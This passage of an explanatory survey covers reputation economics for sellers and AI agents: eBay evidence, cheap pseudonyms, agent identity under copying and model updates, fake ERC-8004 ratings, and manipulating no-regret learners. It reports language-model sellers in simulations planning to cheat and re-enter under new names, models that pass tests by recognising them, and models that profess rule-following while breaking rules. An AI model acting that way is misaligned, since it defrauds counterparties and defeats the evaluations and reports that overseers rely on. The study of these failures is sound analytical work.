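| Seller's cost of high effort | Highest payoff if buyers know the cost | Highest payoff if they don't |
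|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The last column comes from Pei's formula for a very patient seller:

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁).

Here θ is the seller's own cost, θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible, and γ is the probability of high effort that buyers require. The first factor is what the seller could earn by committing to high effort just often enough to be trusted. The second factor reduces that amount, by an extent that depends on the most reliable type. That type has no better type to imitate, so it can't earn more than 0.8. No other type can therefore behave in a way that the most reliable type would profit from copying.

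Sellers with higher costs gain by passing for the other types. In any equilibrium that comes close to these payoffs, the seller with a cost of 0.6 exerts high effort in about 44% of rounds, cheats a trusting buyer in another 44%, and has no buyer in the remaining 11%, with early rounds weighted more heavily. On average, its customers do no better or worse than if they had never dealt with it.

Pei constructs an equilibrium in which a seller can cheat so often and still find buyers. Buyers trust the seller from the start. Its reputation, which is their belief that it has the lowest cost, rises a little after each high effort and falls a little after each low one. Even the lowest-cost seller sometimes cheats, so buyers learn little from one betrayal. A seller with higher costs mixes high and low effort until buyers are nearly certain it has the lowest cost, cheats for certain in the next round,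 and then starts rebuilding its reputation.

This cycle lasts longer the more patient the seller is, but it must end. If the seller cheats too often, it uses up its chances to profit from cheating, and its later payoff is low. Learning also stops if the seller makes a high effort so often that buyers become certain it is the lowest-cost type. From then on, every type makes a high effort when buyers trust it, though in some rounds they don't. Without this second ending, a higher-cost type could build up a claim to more future cheating than buyers would ever accept.

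The result describes the equilibria that are best for the seller, but these may not occur. Pei's model also has equilibria in which nobody ever trusts the seller. The result does show that one broken promise need not end a reputation. When buyers believe that even the best sellers sometimes cheat, they have good reason to forgive a single betrayal, and every other type of seller can take advantage of that.

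### Evidence from eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) helps measure how much a seller loses with its reputation. It reports the first randomized field experiment on an online reputation system. An established eBay dealer with a high reputation sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one lot in each pair under his usual name and the other under a new identity. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots sold under his usual name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

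The same dealer supplied both lots, so the difference can't reflect better goods or service. In their 2003 working paper, Resnick and colleagues put the premium at 7.6% and judged it reasonable given the risk buyers ran.

The premium is a modest deterrent. A seller that takes the money and sends nothing can gain up to the full price of the item. If exposure cost it only the premium, it would take more than 12 later sales to lose as much. Losing the premium would be enough to keep a seller honest if its δ is at least about 0.93 and buyers always report the theft, or at least about 0.96 if they report it half the time. Exposure could also lead to fewer sales or a closed account, which would make the true penalty larger.

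Buyers may react only weakly to complaints. In a second part of the experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared relatively new sellers with and without negative feedback. One or two negative ratings had no effect on the price, even though these sellers had few positive ratings to offset them. Pei cites other studies of online markets in which one recent negative rating had no significant effect on the sales or prices of a seller with many positive ones. Both findings fit the models in which a strategic seller cheats because buyers' beliefs barely change after a bad rating.

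In Cabral and Hortacsu's model in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a seller's first negative rating lowers its reputation, and the seller then makes less effort. Its sales and prices fall, and further negative ratings arrive faster. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers' feedback histories and a separate set of transaction prices were broadly consistent with these predictions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Resnick and colleagues held the goods and the seller fixed, so they measured how buyers react to the rating alone. In the feedback histories, a first negative rating may arrive just as a seller's service is getting worse, so buyers may be reacting to both.

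The honesty condition would also predict a fall in effort after the first complaint, because a seller that has lost part of its reputation has less left to lose. Suppose a complaint has already halved the value of being trusted, so that the seller would lose only 0.5 a round from further exposure. Even if buyers notice every low-quality delivery, the seller now needs a δ of at least 2/3 to stay honest, up from 1/2.

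More recent work suggests that buyers can identify persistently bad sellers quickly. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) combine eBay data with a survey and a model of how people rate. They estimate that after 25 transactions, buyers could predict whether a seller is good or bad correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings are biased. But a seller that is honest in 25 small sales and steals on the 26th would look good until the theft.

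A seller that is about to leave the market has no future sales there for a bad reputation to hurt. Cabral and Hortacsu found evidence that sellers with worse records are more likely to quit, and in the version published in 2010, sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. That pattern could mean that sellers stop trying once they decide to leave, or that a run of complaints drives them out. Their model also allows a seller that quits to return under a new identity, without the old complaints.

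## Whose record it is when an agent can be copied, renamed or updated

The models so far assume one lasting player that delivers the goods, earns the profit and loses trade when its record gets worse. On eBay that player is usually a person, who stays the same person after opening a new account. With an AI agent it is less clear who the player is. A single sale may involve a program that runs for ten minutes, an account that lasts for years, a model that thousands of other firms also use, the company that trained the model, and the firm the agent acts for.

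### Who loses trade and who can change the conduct

Reputation deters cheating only if losing trade matters to someone who can change how the agent behaves. Whether it does depends on what buyers attach the record to.

| The record follows | Who loses trade after cheating | Who can change the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| One running instance | Nobody for long, if the instance closes after its task | The instance, while it runs |
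| The account | The account's owner, until it opens another | The owner, through instructions, tools and the choice of model |
| The model's weights, the numbers that training sets | The developer and every firm that uses the model | The developer, by retraining; with open weights, also anyone who modifies a copy |
| The developer | The developer, across all its models | The developer |
| The person or firm the agent acts for | That person or firm, in all its dealings | That person or firm, by supervising or replacing the agent |

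An instance that closes after one task has no later sales, so its δ is effectively 0 unless it cares about its operator or other copies. Firms that use the same model share any record attached to its weights, so if one of a thousand firms instructs the model to cheat, buyers who blame the model also punish the other 999.

*ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, recommends distinguishing between the model family, the deployed version, the software wrapped around it and the operator. Otherwise a rating system might blame a trustworthy operator for someone else's risky wrapper, or treat several versions of a fast-changing agent as one.

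Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out units with stable goals of their own. They explain the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for what either twin does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment deters Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's misdeeds, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of an agent could resemble either pair. Ten copies that all work for their operator's total profit are like the twins who share their goals, and closing one copy's account removes only a tenth of their trade.

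Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans responsible won't be enough, because operators can't foresee or watch every decision their agents make. This objection is weaker for ordinary sales, where an operator can read complaints afterwards and replace the agent, than for a single large theft, which may be over before the operator hears of it.

### When a new name is free

Even if the right party's reputation suffers, that party may be able to escape the damage by changing its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* that when members can change names freely, a community has to treat newcomers badly.

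Suppose a seller in the running example can cheat and return in the next round under a new name, as some language-model sellers in simulated markets have planned to do. If buyers trusted new names immediately, the seller could earn 3 every round by cheating and then changing its name. Buyers therefore have to make a new name worth less to the seller than an old one.

Suppose they withhold trust from every new name for k rounds. The seller delivers low quality in those rounds, as buyers expect, and earns 1 instead of 2. Cheating then gains it 1 now and costs it 1 in each of the next k rounds, so honesty is at least as good if

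1 ≤ δ + δ² + … + δᵏ.

With a δ of 0.9, the seller loses 0.9 from one round of distrust, which is too little, and 1.71 from two, so k = 2 is enough. For a deal m times the usual size, m replaces the 1 on the left. A deal five times the usual size needs k = 8, because the seller loses 4.70 from seven rounds of distrust and 5.13 from eight.

| Largest deal on which the seller stays honest | Rounds without trust (k) | Loss to an honest newcomer, out of 20 | Combined loss to its first k buyers |
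|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size | 2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 2 times | 3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 5 times | 8 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 8 times | 21 | 8.9 | 42 |

Honest newcomers suffer too, because buyers can't tell them from returning cheats. An honest seller would earn a discounted total of 20 if buyers trusted it at once, and eight rounds of distrust reduce that by 28%. Its buyers in those rounds also lose, since each gets 1 from the basic version instead of 3 from the premium one. With a δ of 0.9, no finite period of distrust is long enough to deter a seller from cheating on a deal nine times the usual size.

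Buyers would have reason to be wary of new names even if they weren't trying to deter anyone. Suppose nine in ten sellers are honest and keep each name for 100 rounds, while the rest cheat and take a new name every round. Only about 8% of new names would then belong to honest sellers.

In the 1999 working version of Friedman and Resnick's paper, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can see the history of every name. After each round some players leave and the same number join. Newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the community earns about 5% less than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the community is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

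That result depends on the mistakes. Without them, players could trust every newcomer and agree that everyone would stop cooperating if anyone cheated. But if each of 1,000 players makes a mistake once in 100 rounds, about ten make one in every round, so cooperation would collapse almost immediately under that agreement.

The dues can take forms other than distrust, but any form must reduce a newcomer's payoff by at least m/δ to deter cheating on a deal of size m. For an ordinary sale in the example, that is about 1.11. A newcomer could pay its first buyer that amount up front, and both would do better than under two rounds of distrust. Entry fees and refundable deposits are other options, though Friedman and Resnick warn that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor newcomers.

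They also propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who is applying and issues each person at most one name for each community. The applicant encrypts the chosen name before the intermediary signs it, so even the intermediary can't link the name to the person. Other members distrust anyone without such a name, and someone who cheats can't get another. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to people or firms, because an operator could get around a limit of one name per instance by starting another instance.

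### A good name as a temptation

In the running example, a trusted seller's deals stay the same size however long its record is. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose business grows with its reputation. The agent earns a fee on the money it handles, but can instead take some of that money and start again with a damaged record or a new name. A better reputation makes honesty more valuable but also gives the agent more to steal.

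For example, suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles each round and could steal all of it. Ignoring the cost of providing good service, it would gain an extra 95% of that round's money by stealing. If returning to business costs a fixed $50, stealing leaves the agent worse off in that round only if it handles less than about $53. The fixed cost therefore deters small agents from stealing but hardly affects large ones.

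Future fees grow with the agent's volume, so they are a better deterrent, but only for a patient agent. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, all its future fees are worth less to the agent than half of one round's volume. At 0.99, the agent stays honest if theft would shut it out of business for at least 22 rounds.

Gatta and colleagues note that an agent that keeps its name after cheating also keeps its long history, while one that takes a new name starts with almost none. An agent free to choose would keep its name when a complaint barely lowers its score and change it otherwise, so it would face only the milder penalty, either the lower score or the lost history.

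### Fake reviewers and traded names

Free names also let one operator pose as many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A seller can open a hundred accounts and use them to praise itself or complain about its rivals. Buyers who count those reviews as independent evidence quickly become more confident than they should be. A limit on names helps only if it applies to reviewers as well as sellers.

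A seller with a good name can also sell it. In the running example with k = 8, a trusted name is worth 5.7 more than a new one to an honest newcomer. A seller about to retire therefore still has a reason to protect its name during its last sale, if the name's buyer would notice a recent complaint. But a cheat expecting one very large deal could outbid the honest newcomer for the name. According to Friedman and Resnick, in a 1999 model by the economist Steven Tadelis, names may pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, which makes a name less informative to buyers but not worthless.

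### When an update changes the type

Trading a name gives it a new owner, but an AI agent's type can change while its name, owner and record stay the same. This happens when the operator switches to another model or the developer updates the current one.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of such a switch in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). They gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. Each model then made decisions about workplace rules in 12 regulated fields while someone pushed it to break them. Gemma4-31B complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8%. Switching between Gemma and either of the others changed the compliance rate by more than chance would explain, while switching between DeepSeek and GLM did not.

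The differences are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely statistically significant. Still, a switch from Gemma to GLM would more than double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Even if outsiders saw every decision without error and began with even odds that a switch had happened, they would need about 310 decisions on average to become 99% sure.

The shared description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other two models. Telling the models that their identity and values had survived a recent update didn't help. These findings matter for proposals such as *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), which defines a lasting agent by its identity, memory and code and treats the model as a replaceable part. That may suit a user who wants a personal assistant to remember unfinished work, but a buyer who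 wants to predict an agent's honesty also needs to know which model is running.

An agent's memories can also change its behaviour. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent built up memories under a description that told it to be decisive and add few caveats. Restoring its original, more cautious description did not restore its original behaviour. A rating system that tracked only model versions would miss this kind of change.

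Buyers can account for updates by trusting old evidence less. Suppose they are 99% sure that a seller is honest, and each update has a 5% chance of turning an honest seller into the type of cheat whose reviews are good 80% of the time. An update lowers their confidence to 94%. With the review rates used earlier, an honest seller needs about 20 more reviews to get back to 99%, or about 400 sales if one buyer in twenty leaves a review.

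This doubt also gives each review more influence. A bad review that lowers buyers' confidence from 99% to 96% would lower it from 94% to 80% if they started out less sure. Sellers that update often may therefore have more reason to be careful than sellers whose reputation is nearly settled.

Wiping the record at every update would be a mistake, because a seller that knows buyers will then treat it as a newcomer loses nothing by cheating just before the update. Keeping the whole record is also risky, since an operator could earn trust with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. A record that follows both the operator and the model version would reduce both problems, because the operator would still lose trade after the update.

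### What one copy reveals about another

Copies of a model have the same weights, so buyers can learn about one from the others. If all copies are the same type, the 98 reviews needed to tell an honest seller from the 80% cheat could come from 98 different copies. A new account running a well-known model might then be trusted on its first day.

In practice, copies have different instructions, tools and memories. Suppose buyers are 99% sure that a model is honest by default, but one operator in five instructs it to cheat. They can then be only 79% sure that any particular seller using the model is honest, and no amount of evidence about other copies can raise that above 80%. A 79% chance is enough for the buyers in the running example, but not for a buyer who needs a 95% chance of high quality.

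A shared record can strengthen deterrence when buyers rarely notice cheating. With a δ of 0.9 and a 10% chance of detection, a single seller gains 1 by cheating and loses 0.9 on average, so it cheats. Suppose one operator runs ten copies, and buyers stop trusting all of them once they catch any. If all ten cheat in the same round, the operator gains 10 but loses about 59 on average, because buyers have a 65% chance of catching at least one.

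A shared record deters cheating only if the operator bears the whole loss. If the ten copies belong to ten firms, a firm that cheats still gains 1 and loses only 0.9 in its own trade, while the other nine firms bear the rest of the damage. A shared record also means that a mistaken judgment about one copy hurts them all. If buyers wrongly condemn 1% of honest deliveries, ten copies with a shared record have nearly a 10% chance of losing their good record in each round.

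### Inspecting the agent

The newcomer problem arises because buyers can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat. Developers and auditors can test an AI model before it trades, or examine its code, which may show that it is committed to honesty even if it has no long record. If the inspection were perfect, a returning cheat could pass only by switching to an honest model.

Suppose an honest model always passes a certain test and a cheating one passes it 30% of the time. One pass is then as much evidence of honesty as about 13 reviews, and several independent tests could replace dozens of reviews. But if half of all cheating models recognise tests and behave well in them, passing any number of tests can at most double the odds that a model is honest, so buyers who start out thinking there is a 1% chance of honesty would never get above 2%.

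Asking the model is even less informative. All the models in Kang and colleagues' experiment expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, even when they later broke them.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers whether AI systems could trust each other by reading each other's code. In theory, programs can cooperate this way by making their choices depend on what is in each other's code. Leskelä doubts that this applies to systems built by current methods, whose workings may be as hard to read as a human brain. Even if one agent understood how another generally makes decisions, it might not be able to predict what the other would do in a particular negotiation.

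Even a fully readable agent might have set up something harmful in its surroundings before it was inspected. An agent could also contain a trustworthy module and use it dishonestly. Leskelä suggests that trust could spread through chains of agents instead. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, then B can vouch for C to A, though one unreliable link makes the whole chain unreliable.

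An inspection also covers only what the inspector saw. The buyer still needs proof that the seller is running the same weights with the same instructions and tools, and a later update makes the result out of date.

### Identity schemes in 2026

Standards bodies have concentrated on showing whom an agent acts for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month it also released a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In November, Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft had drawn more than 600 formal responses.

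Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he calls for agents with a verifiable identity, limits set by a human, and authority that the human can withdraw. In Arbel and colleagues' terms, this is thin identity. It would help a buyer find the responsible person after a bad sale, but it wouldn't show how the agent had behaved before.

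Some researchers have proposed broader identity schemes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving each agent a lasting digital identifier and recording its reputation in signed credentials similar to licences. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every copy its own identifier and record which agent it came from. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifying an agent by cryptographic keys, fingerprints of its algorithm and behaviour, and a statement of who is liable for it. This is partly meant to catch operators who clone agents or swap their models to escape a bad record.

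Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AIs. Only actions signed with the company's digital certificate would count as its own, and it could lose its property if it caused harm. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste or steal the company's resources. If so, the company that loses property for misconduct would also be able to prevent it. This requires AIs to judge each other's goals, and the difficulty of doing so is also what makes inspection hard.

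The largest public experiment so far is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a protocol for listing and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. It has separate registries for agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of agents' work. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also edit the file that describes the agent. An agent can therefore keep its rating after its owner or model changes. According to the specification, fake reviewers can inflate ratings, and registration can't guarantee that an agent is harmless or does what it advertises.

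In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how people used the protocol on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% on each chain had a valid description that listed at least one service. They found no working version of the registry for independent checks.

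The ratings were no more reliable. An early draft of the protocol required an agent to authorise each reviewer, but the deployed version accepts feedback from anyone except the agent's owner and operators, and requires no proof of purchase. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. One fake top rating was enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100, at a median cost of 0.27 to 5.5 cents, depending on the chain.

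Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as likely fakes if their accounts got their first money from the same source. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left, compared with 16% on Ethereum. Shared funding is indirect evidence, since unrelated people could also get money from the same source, but many of the flagged groups also reused the same scores and labels across long lists of agents.

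*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), a separate study of Ethereum alone, also found many registrations and little sign of working agents. Participants in an online discussion of another Ethereum study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, objected that high fees push activity to other chains and that much of it may happen off the public record. The data from Base only partly resolve this objection. Fees there are far lower and feedback is far more plentiful, but about 95% of the feedback came from reviewers with no record of the kind of payment the protocol's users would normally make. The median agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received about 70 cents, so little money was at stake.

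## Agents that learn from experience instead of reasoning about types

The reputation theorems assume buyers who start with a belief about the seller's type and update it by Bayes' rule. Much of the software that bids, buys or ranks sellers instead tries its options, records what each one earned and shifts towards those that did well. A steady seller can still win the trust of such a buyer, but a seller that understands how the buyer learns may be able to exploit it.

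### Regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the one option that turned out best. Suppose a buyer in the running example makes ten purchases, and the seller delivers high quality in six of them. Always trusting the seller would have earned the buyer 18, and never trusting it would have earned 16. If the buyer earned 17, its regret is 1, or 0.1 per purchase.

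A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the other side does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard one, exponential weights, also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights. It keeps a running total of what each option would have earned in every past round, then chooses an option at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the option's total.

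With k options, payoffs between 0 and h, and a learning rate suited to n rounds, the algorithm's average regret is at most

2h√(ln k / n).

For the buyer in the running example, k is 2 and h is 3, so the limit is 0.5 per round over 100 rounds and 0.05 per round over 10,000.

### Commitment without a prior

If a seller always delivers high quality, each round in which the buyer withholds trust earns the buyer 2 instead of 3 and adds 1 to its regret. If the buyer's average regret shrinks to zero, so must the share of rounds in which it withholds trust. The same reasoning applies to any fixed strategy with a single best response, so a seller can establish a commitment by playing such a strategy, even if the buyer has never considered what type of seller it is.

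Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player facing any no-regret learner can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff if the game is long enough. They assume that the player knows the learner's payoffs and that none of the learner's options is redundant.

In the running example, the Stackelberg payoff is 2.5 if the seller can commit to random quality. If the seller randomly delivers high quality in 55% of sales, then over a million sales the buyer fails to trust it at most 5% of the time on average. The seller earns at least 2.35 a round, compared with about 2 if it were always honest. A no-regret buyer can therefore learn to trust a seller that cheats it almost half the time.

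Learning without a prior can also be slow. An exponential-weights buyer with a learning rate suited to 10,000 rounds withholds trust from an honest seller about 250 times on average. A Bayesian buyer that starts with a 1% belief that the seller is the honest type withholds trust at most six times.

Deng and colleagues count all rounds equally, but a seller that discounts the future may not be willing to wait for the buyer's trust. With a δ of 0.99, honesty towards this slow learner is worth about 1.13 a round, while cheating from the first sale is worth about 1.87, because the buyer takes so long to stop trusting. Honesty beats constant cheating only if δ is above about 0.998. With a much faster learner, which doubles an option's weight for every 3 points that option earns, the threshold falls to about 0.88. But Hartline notes that noise misleads fast learners more easily.

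These calculations assume that the buyer can work out what each option would have earned. A buyer that sees only the result of its own choice faces a bandit problem, and must keep trying every option to learn which is better. With the settings Hartline gives for 10,000 rounds, such a buyer would choose each of its two options at least 2.6% of the time. These occasional purchases can give an honest seller a chance to prove itself to a distrustful buyer who would otherwise buy nothing and learn nothing, but they also give a dishonest seller regular opportunities to cheat.

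### Playing one way, then switching

Deng and colleagues proved that an agent playing against a no-regret learner with only two options can't average more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run, even by changing strategy over time. With three options, the agent can sometimes average more, as their example shows. In each cell of the table, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the learner's.

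| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.1 stands for a small positive number that shrinks as the game gets longer. Top can be read as honest conduct, Bottom as cheating, and Mid as a precaution, such as an audit, that is worth taking only against a cheat.

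The agent's Stackelberg payoff is 0. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which leaves the agent with −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, the agent averages at most 0 whichever option the learner picks.

Now suppose the learner picks whichever option has the highest total so far, and the agent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. These are the totals that the learner's options would have earned:

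| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Game ends |

The agent builds up a good record and then exploits it, earning nothing for 550 rounds and then 2 a round for 450, an average of 0.9. Mid would have been the learner's best choice throughout the second half, but Mid's total was so low after the first half that it only catches up when the game ends.

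The same plan works against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an option whose total payoff is far behind the best. Many common algorithms are mean-based, including exponential weights. In a long game, the agent's average payoff approaches 1.

A seller can similarly exploit a mean-based bidder in repeated auctions. Hartline recounts a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues showing that a seller who changes the auction over time can extract nearly everything the goods are worth to such a bidder. This is more than the seller could get from a bidder that responded as well as possible to a fixed auction.

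### Swap regret

The learner in the example has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and would not have earned more by playing any single option in every round. Its mistake appears only when the rounds are grouped by what it chose. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, it could have earned 450 more by playing Mid.

Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is the most a learner could have gained by following a rule such as "whenever I played Right, play Mid instead", with one replacement allowed for each option. Here it is 450, or 0.45 a round. The buyer in the running example is protected because, with only two options, a learner whose regret vanishes also has vanishing swap regret.

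A learner with vanishing swap regret can't be exploited in this way. Over the rounds in which it played Right, Right must have been close to its best response to the agent's average conduct. The agent could have committed to that average conduct from the start and received the same response, so it earned no more than about its Stackelberg payoff in those rounds. The same argument covers the rounds in which the learner played Left or Mid.

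Blum and Mansour found a way to turn ordinary no-regret algorithms into ones with vanishing swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner chose that option. When the learner in the example switches to Right, its choices depend on the copy for Right, which has little data from the agent's honest period. That copy soon learns that Mid would earn 1 a round, so the agent has little time to profit from the switch.

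This protection may take a long time to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner prefers one option to another by only 0.01 a round. If its swap regret is still 0.005 a round, a manipulator can earn 0.5 a round more than its Stackelberg payoff of 0. The protection also requires stronger conditions when the learner has private information, such as a bidder's value for an item.

A learner that knows something about its likely opponents can do more than avoid exploitation. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner that knows how likely each of several types of opponent is and must choose its algorithm before play begins. The paper shows how to efficiently compute the best no-regret algorithm for this learner. In effect, the learner offers each type of opponent a pattern of play and switches to a no-swap-regret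 algorithm if the opponent deviates.

### Scores that average the whole history

Many rating systems resemble a mean-based learner because they average all of an agent's past conduct. Suppose buyers in the running example trust a seller as long as at least half of its past deliveries were high quality. A seller that delivers high quality 500 times and then low quality 500 times keeps their trust throughout and earns an average of 2.5 a round.

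The seller could get close to the same 2.5 by cheating at random just under half the time. The switch doesn't increase its profit, because buyers have only two options, but it changes which buyers get cheated. The first 500 earn 3 each, and the last 500 earn nothing.

Real buyers often have more options, such as paying for an inspection or placing a smaller order. A whole-history average can then make precautions look wasteful long after the agent has started cheating, as the low total for Mid did in the example. A rating system could use the idea behind swap regret and group the agent's conduct by how buyers dealt with it at the time. For instance, it could show separately what the agent delivered to buyers who skipped the inspection.

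### Steering a learner without knowing its payoffs

Deng and colleagues assume that the agent knows the learner's payoffs exactly. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) asked whether an agent that doesn't know them can still secure its Stackelberg payoff. They proved that no strategy guarantees this if the agent knows only that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm. Even if there are just two possibilities for the learner's payoffs, every strategy will fall well short of the Stackelberg payoff in one of them against some no-regret algorithm.

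The agent can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates its choices. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. In one, the learner has two options and always shifts its behaviour toward a higher payoff. In the other, the agent knows the formula and step sizes the learner uses. In both cases, the agent spends a small share of the game estimating the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for error.

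A seller could use the first method to find out how much cheating a buyer will tolerate. It would deliver high quality at some rate, watch whether the buyer's trust rises or falls, and adjust the rate. Ten accurate tests, each halving the range of possible thresholds, would locate the threshold to within 0.1 percentage points.

Learning is harder when the other side also plans ahead. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players that each choose a learning algorithm to maximise long-run payoff. One knows the game and the other has only partial information. The informed player can always get its Stackelberg payoff in some equilibrium, but in some games the less informed player can't get its own in any equilibrium. Either the less informed player never learns enough about the game, or using what it learned would give the informed player a reason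 to behave differently and stop it from learning.

If both players start out uncertain, the one with worse information can sometimes do better, because it may learn what it's missing faster. These results suggest that agents are easiest to manipulate when they respond predictably and don't plan ahead. Keeping an agent's payoffs private gives some protection, but less if its learning rule is public.

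### How hard it is to find the best exploitation

Even an agent that knows a learner's payoffs and algorithm may struggle to find the most profitable way to exploit it. In an early result, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) proved in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that finding the best sequence of moves against a learner that always picks the option with the best total so far is intractable unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But their proof only concerned the difference between earning T and T − 1 over T rounds, and this learner isn't no-regret.

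*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) extended the result to learners that use exponential weights and to losses that grow with the number of rounds. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best exploitation. The proof builds games in which planning the best sequence of moves amounts to solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

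In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (October 2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved the same for a wide range of mean-based learners, even if the agent can randomise in every round. In their games, the agent must first "activate" points in a network and later "harvest" them for reward. Activating two linked points sets off an alarm that limits the reward, so earning close to the maximum requires finding a large set of points with no links between them, which is known to be a hard problem.

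These results give learners less protection than they might seem to:

- They rule out an efficient method that comes close to the best exploitation in every game. A much simpler plan can still be profitable, like the single switch in Deng and colleagues' example.
- The hard games have many options, and their number grows with the length of the game. In a game as small as the running example, finding a good strategy is easy.
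- Assos and colleagues' 2025 paper lists efficient methods for exploiting learners in auctions, contracts and persuasion, and for optimising against exponential weights when each side has two options. These include many of the settings in which commercial agents would meet.
- An agent can still secure its Stackelberg payoff, which is easy to compute when it knows both sides' payoffs.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that near-optimal play is easy to compute in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But a no-regret learner's losses are already limited in these games. Computational hardness therefore protects learners mainly from perfect exploitation in large, complicated games. A learner that needs protection from simpler manipulation would do better to reduce its swap regret.

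### When the seller is learning

If the agent whose reputation is at stake is also a no-regret learner, it will end up cheating. A seller's regret is calculated as if buyers would have made the same choices whatever the seller did. With those choices held fixed, low quality earns the seller 1 more in every round, so a no-regret seller must deliver low quality almost every time. A no-regret buyer then learns not to trust it, and both earn 1 a round.

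Reinforcement learning can avoid this mistake because it trains an agent to maximise its total reward over time, including rewards that arrive many steps after an action. But the agent has to try different actions to discover their effects, and this exploration looks like cheating to buyers.

Suppose a seller has learned to deliver high quality but still explores by picking an option at random in 10% of rounds, so it delivers low quality in 5%. Buyers cannot distinguish it from a seller that deliberately cheats at that rate, however many reviews they read. If buyers never forgive a low-quality delivery and δ is 0.99, exploration also reduces the seller's expected total from 200 to about 118, not much more than the 102 it would get by cheating immediately.

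The seller could explore in a simulation instead, or explore less when its reputation is at stake. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) links an agent's exploration to its reputation and, as the title indicates, finds that this helps cooperation.

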